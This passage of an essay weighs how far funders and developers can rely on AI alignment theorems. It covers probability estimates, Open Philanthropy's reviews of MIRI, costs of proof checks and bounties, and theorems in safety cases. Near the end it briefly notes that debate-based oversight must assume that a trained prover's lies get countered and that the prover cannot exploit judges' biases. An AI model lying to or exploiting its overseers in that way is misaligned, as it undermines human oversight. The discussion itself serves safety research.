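The resampling theorem also suggests that 40% may be too low an estimate of how often false theorems pass some numerical tests, because searches can easily miss failures at tiny probabilities. If false theorems pass 90% of the time, 180 of the 200 false theorems pass, along with 784 true ones, and passing raises the chance that a theorem is true only from 80% to 81%.

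A re-proof then raises the reader's confidence from 81% to 96.5%, compared with a rise from 91% to 98.4% in the original calculation. The reader loses nearly all the benefit of the numerical test but little final confidence, because the re-proof is much stronger evidence. Without a re-proof, the difference between 81% and 91% could matter a great deal.

A failure also becomes less informative. With these figures, 16 true theorems and 20 false ones would fail, so a theorem that failed would still have a 44% chance of being true. When false theorems rarely fail a test, a pass and a failure are both weak evidence, until someone confirms the violation exactly.

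### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Nobody has measured how often false alignment theorems pass numerical tests, or how often outsiders produce mistaken proofs of them. A critic can fairly say that the calculation turns several guesses into a figure that looks scientific, and that someone who wants a particular answer can choose the guesses that produce it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar complaint about estimates of the danger from AI. It argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and have to come from experts' qualitative judgements, but that people who must choose have nothing better, and that doing nothing is also a choice. This is true, but it shows only that people have to use rough numbers, not that the results deserve much trust.

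A better reply is to change the guesses and see what happens to the answer:

| Changed guess | Chance that the theorem is true | Chance that it is true and applies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 29.5% |
| Starting chance of 65%, not 80% | 96.6% | 29.0% |
| False theorems pass the numerical test 90% of the time, not 40% | 96.5% | 29.0% |
| The outsider accepts 60% of false theorems, not 15% | 93.9% | 28.2% |
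| All three of these changes | 76.2% | 22.9% |
| Assumptions hold with a chance of 10%, not 30% | 98.4% | 9.8% |
| Assumptions hold with a chance of 60%, not 30% | 98.4% | 59.0% |

Making all three guesses about the proof more pessimistic lowers the final estimate of 29.5% by less than seven percentage points, while plausible changes to the guess about the assumptions can put it anywhere from 10% to 59%. The estimate is too uncertain to report to the nearest half a point, but we can be fairly sure that the assumptions are the main source of doubt.

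Ord and colleagues defend their own method in a similar way. They suppose there is a 90% chance that their argument is wrong and that people should take experts' figures at face value. In their example, the estimate would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the experts' one in a billion. The correction is too large for moderate errors in the guesses to cancel.

The weak point is sometimes the proof rather than the assumptions, as it was in OCB2. If engineers design a system to satisfy a theorem's assumptions, as cryptographers do, the chance that the assumptions hold might be 95%. The same two checks would then raise the chance that the theorem is true and applies from 76% to 93%, so checking the proof would be well worth the effort.

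A reader can write down the likelihoods before seeing the result of a check, which makes it harder to choose convenient numbers. Two people who disagree about a theorem can both do this and compare each figure. They may find that they agree about the proof and differ only over whether the assumptions hold, which checking the proof won't settle.

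## Whether strategy and funding decisions should rest on such theorems

An 80% chance that a theorem is true and applies may be plenty for a small grant but far too little for releasing an AI system, mainly because a release is harder to undo if the theorem turns out to be wrong.

| Decision | Can people reverse a mistake? | Checking to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Funding more work on a theory | Mostly. The funder can stop paying, and the researchers may find the error themselves | A careful reading of the statement and a search for easy counterexamples |
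| Dropping a rival line of research | Slowly, if at all. The researchers find other jobs, and nobody is left to notice the mistake | A re-proof by an outsider, and a check that the theorem's assumptions cover the rival methods |
| Advising a laboratory or government | Partly. The adviser can withdraw the advice, but a law or plan that follows it may stay in place | A line-by-line reading by an outsider, and a written list of assumptions for the recipient's own experts to dispute |
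| Deploying a system on the strength of a guarantee | Perhaps not, because the system may do harm before anyone finds the error | A re-proof or formalization, attempts to break the method, and tests of every assumption on the actual system |

A decision based on a theorem can lead to others that are harder to reverse. A funder with a fixed budget that doubles its support for one theory has to take the money from something else, and a laboratory may deploy a system because of advice it received. It is safest to check the theorem as thoroughly as the least reversible decision likely to follow would require.

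### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking organisation, considered giving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI is a nonprofit that then worked mainly on the mathematics of idealised reasoning. Open Philanthropy's staff found this work hard to judge, so they set up a review of five of MIRI's best recent results. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too long to settle. The probability that some very distant digit of π is a 7, for instance, should be about 1/10, even though the definition of π already determines the digit. The fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

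Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. It also used Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei as technical advisers. According to an email reproduced in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016), the outside reviewers judged whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and how much they improved our understanding of reasoning. The advisers judged how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more such results would make AI safer.

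Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains most of the reviews of the three finished papers:

| Paper | Reviewers | The mathematics | Its importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem prover that reasons about its own logic | One outsider, two advisers | Impressive, with a working program as the main evidence | A milestone for the outsider, but both advisers doubted that practical AI systems would face the problem |
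| Inductive coherence, a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims | Two outsiders, two advisers | Apparently sound | Neither outsider was impressed |
| A way to make predictions when results arrive after ever longer delays | Two outsiders, two advisers | One outsider found gaps in the main proof, and the other doubted its rigour | A small advance at most |

Kosoy's unfinished draft on approximate predictions received very mixed reviews. No outsider reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, judged it from a presentation.

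Open Philanthropy's staff considered the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, roughly what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Dewey had spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, especially how it would make AI safer. The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

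Open Philanthropy decided to grant MIRI $500,000. Its reasons included doubts about its own evaluation, MIRI's early work in drawing attention to alignment, the chance that the research would improve, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. None of these reasons depends on a proof being correct. It did not give more because it doubted the research's relevance and pace of progress, and flawless proofs would not have removed those doubts.

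### What the outside readers found

Proof-checking found gaps in the paper on delayed results. The paper's method compares rival forecasters and, under strong assumptions, eventually predicts as well as the best of them. The proof treats part of this comparison as a game of chance in which, given everything known so far, the expected gain in the next round is zero. One outsider pointed out that the number of rounds depended on later results, so information the proof treated as past might reveal something about the future. Similarly, if someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, anyone who knows they stopped after the third toss knows it landed heads.

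The same reviewer found that the proof applied a bound for fixed numbers to a random one. For example, the chance that a die shows at least 5 is one in three, but if you replace 5 with the number the die shows, the chance becomes 1.

The reviewer concluded that the proof did not establish the result, but suspected that someone could repair it with considerable effort. Soares, who was MIRI's executive director, agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, posted clarifications that Soares said confirm that nothing leaks from the future. He did not say whether they also fix the problem with the random number, for which the reviewer had suggested a remedy.

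The other two published reviews of the paper did not report these gaps. The second outsider complained of hand-waving but objected to different passages, and the adviser called the technical quality reasonable. The outsiders also disagreed about how hard the result was. The one who had found the gaps thought an expert could reproduce it in a couple of weeks but might need a month or two to write a correct proof, while the other thought a competent graduate student would need a day or two. The longer estimate is probably related to the gaps that reviewer found.

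Before the reviews, Soares told Open Philanthropy that he saw about a 60% chance that an outsider's verdict would be "meh", both for inductive coherence and for the paper on delays. MIRI predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, the lukewarm reviews are little evidence about its progress. But Soares had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. The reviews were therefore more informative about correctness than about progress, although the decision depended mainly on progress and relevance.

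### The larger grant in 2017

Open Philanthropy (2017) then gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its annual budget. One reason was that it had by then made several other grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. The more important reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with a comparable reputation and interest in AI safety who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

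Even so, its advisers' opinions, on balance, left Open Philanthropy sceptical. It concluded only that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That is a sensible standard for a grant, because a funder can accept many failures if a few projects succeed. But such a chance would be a poor reason to tell a laboratory to build its safety plans around logical induction.

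One expert's enthusiasm is also weaker evidence if the funder consulted many experts. Suppose each of ten experts independently has a 10% chance of being very positive about work with no lasting value. The chance that at least one will be very positive is about 65%. Funders should therefore record how many experts they consulted, including those who were unimpressed.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, and its view of the basic case for and against MIRI had changed little. Across all three grants, the correctness of particular proofs seems to have mattered mostly as evidence of the researchers' ability.

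### When a check is worth its price

Other grants do depend on a theorem. Suppose, for illustration, that a funder is about to spend $500,000 on work that builds on one. An outside check costs $20,000 and finds 70% of errors. Finding one saves $300,000, because the rest of the work would be useful anyway. The expected saving is

chance of an error × chance of finding it × amount saved.

At a 15% chance of error, the check's expected benefit is 0.15 × 0.70 × $300,000, or $31,500, which is more than the check costs. At 5%, the benefit is $10,500, and the funder should skip the check. The break-even point is about 9.5%. Since 15% was the starting estimate for an alignment theorem that no outsider has checked, the check is usually worth buying for a long proof in unfamiliar notation, but not for a short elementary one.

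The answer also depends on how good the checker is. Only one of the three published reviews of MIRI's paper on delays reported the gaps, though one of the reviewers, the adviser, had the job of judging relevance. If a single reader finds only a third of errors, the expected saving at a 15% chance of error falls to $15,000, and the check no longer pays for itself. False alarms also cost money. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of true theorems, and each rejection stops work worth $100,000 more than it costs, the expected loss is about $4,250.

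A cheap test can be worthwhile when a full check is not. For example, a numerical test that costs $2,000 and finds 30% of errors would have an expected saving of $4,500 even at a 5% chance of error. Funders can also share the cost of a full check. If two funders plan similar grants on the same theorem, their combined expected saving from the full check is $21,000 at a 5% chance of error, so they should pay for it together, although neither should buy it alone.

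When more is at stake, a much smaller chance of error justifies a check. If a developer would lose $30 million by deploying a system because of a false guarantee, the $20,000 check is worth buying even if the chance of an error is one in a thousand.

The same formula works for checking relevance. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the theorem does not apply to the systems the funder cares about, and that an expert paid $20,000 would discover the mismatch half the time. The expected saving is 0.70 × 0.50 × $300,000, or $105,000, more than three times the saving from the proof check. In a case like this, the funder should buy the relevance check first. Open Philanthropy's emphasis on relevance was therefore reasonable.

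### Ways to buy a check

Hiring a reviewer is the simplest method, but the reviewer earns the same fee for skimming as for verifying every line. Specific questions help, and Open Philanthropy provided a set of them when it sought reviews of Joe Carlsmith's report on alignment, adding that short answers were fine. According to the instructions on one reviewer's form, Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Carlsmith would see the answers by default so that he could improve the next version, but reviewers could also comment privately. For a theorem, the funder might ask which lemmas the reviewer verified, which they took on trust, and which small cases they tried.

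A bounty pays only for success, but it also creates work for whoever has to judge the entries. Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a system with a good stochastic natural latent always has a deterministic one that is nearly as good. Readers posted several promising approaches but no proof. One reader proposed a possible counterexample in which every deterministic latent they had tried was more than five times as bad as the stochastic one, whereas Wentworth and Lorell had hoped for a factor of two or three. Someone else spotted a mistake in the description, and the correction took more than two weeks. Another deterministic latent then turned out to be only about 2.5 times as bad.

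Wentworth and Lorell had already closed the bounty when Gillen and Harwood refuted the resampling theorem. A bounty for counterexamples to the published theorem would have rewarded the refutation directly. Counterexamples are also easier to judge than proofs, because anyone can calculate both sides to enough digits of precision.

A $500 prize would not pay for a serious search like Gillen and Harwood's, which took about 20 hours. Suppose a checker charges $150 an hour, and there is a 15% chance of an error and a 70% chance of finding it in 20 hours. The checker would have a 10.5% chance of winning, so the prize would have to be nearly $29,000 for the expected winnings to cover $3,000 of work. Smaller prizes mostly attract people who would enjoy the work anyway. If nobody claims the prize, the sponsor can't tell whether the theorem is sound or nobody looked.

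Large prizes can attract many critics when entrants don't first have to learn a difficult theory. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for considerations that might change its views on AI timelines and catastrophic risk, and received 135 submissions. The $5 million MIRI wanted for prizes in 2016 was for answering open technical questions, not for checking existing answers.

When a funder supports a re-proof, it pays for the researchers' time, whatever the result. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, paid for Harwood's part of the later work on natural latents. He and Gillen have reported partial results so far, and a bounty for a full proof would have paid nothing for them.

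Formalization suits theorems with a settled statement and few new definitions. In 2016, an outside reviewer of MIRI's theorem prover guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. AI provers can now do much of the work, so a funder may mainly be paying someone to write the formal statement.

For a forum theorem with a ten-page proof, a funder could start by paying an expert for a day to read the statement and try small cases. If the grant still depends on the theorem, the funder could next pay someone to re-prove it. After that, the funder can keep a bounty for counterexamples open for as long as people rely on the result.

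### Whether to demand checks early

The usual argument against requiring outside checks before a theory guides strategy is that demanding them early slows the search for the right theory. Yudkowsky made a version of this argument in notes that Soares published with MIRI's comments. He thought progress at this stage mainly means seeing a problem clearly. His example was Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for making an AI system indifferent to whether someone switches it off. The proposal failed completely, but it turned a vague worry into a problem people could work on. Yudkowsky expected methods that eventually work to have very simple cores, and he saw difficult proofs as a sign that researchers were still confused.

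Logical induction gives some support to the view that funders should judge related results together. Soares agreed that neither inductive coherence nor the method for delayed results was especially compelling on its own. MIRI was interested because the simplest ways of achieving each seemed incompatible, and its attempts to combine them led to logical induction. A funder who judged the two papers separately would have missed the reason for MIRI's interest.

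Reviews also take up researchers' time. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 partly because it believed MIRI had put several times as much effort into the review as nonprofits usually do to earn a participation grant from GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

But Yudkowsky's argument does not justify relying on an unchecked theorem. If the benefit comes from stating a problem clearly, a strategist can use the clear statement and ignore the theorem. Someone whose plan works only if the theorem is true needs the theorem to be checked, even if the theory is at an early stage.

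Supporters of an unproductive theory could also use this argument, since they can always say that outsiders don't yet understand the theory. Open Philanthropy responded by giving a smaller grant with a time limit. It expected that renewing its support in two years would require a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the theory's relevance, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit. This let MIRI continue exploring without asking anyone else to act on its theorems. The theorems need a full check once people outside the project plan to act on them.

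### Theorems in safety cases

A developer who relies on a theorem when deploying a system may present it as part of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable systems should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. It counts training as development, so on this view a developer might need a safety case before a training run.

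A theorem can supply only one step of a safety case. A developer who relied on the guarantee for prover-estimator debate would also have to show that both debaters have access to the same heuristics, that the trained estimator is good enough to counter the prover's lies, and that the prover cannot exploit biases in the human judges. These claims need experimental evidence, which before a training run would have to come from smaller systems. Other evidence is scarce at that stage, so a theorem is especially tempting, but its assumptions are also hardest to check then.

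A reviewer can judge how much a safety case depends on a theorem by removing the theorem and asking whether the remaining evidence still supports the conclusion. If it does, the theorem needs little checking. Otherwise, the developer should not go ahead until outsiders have checked the proof and tested whether its assumptions hold for the developer's system.
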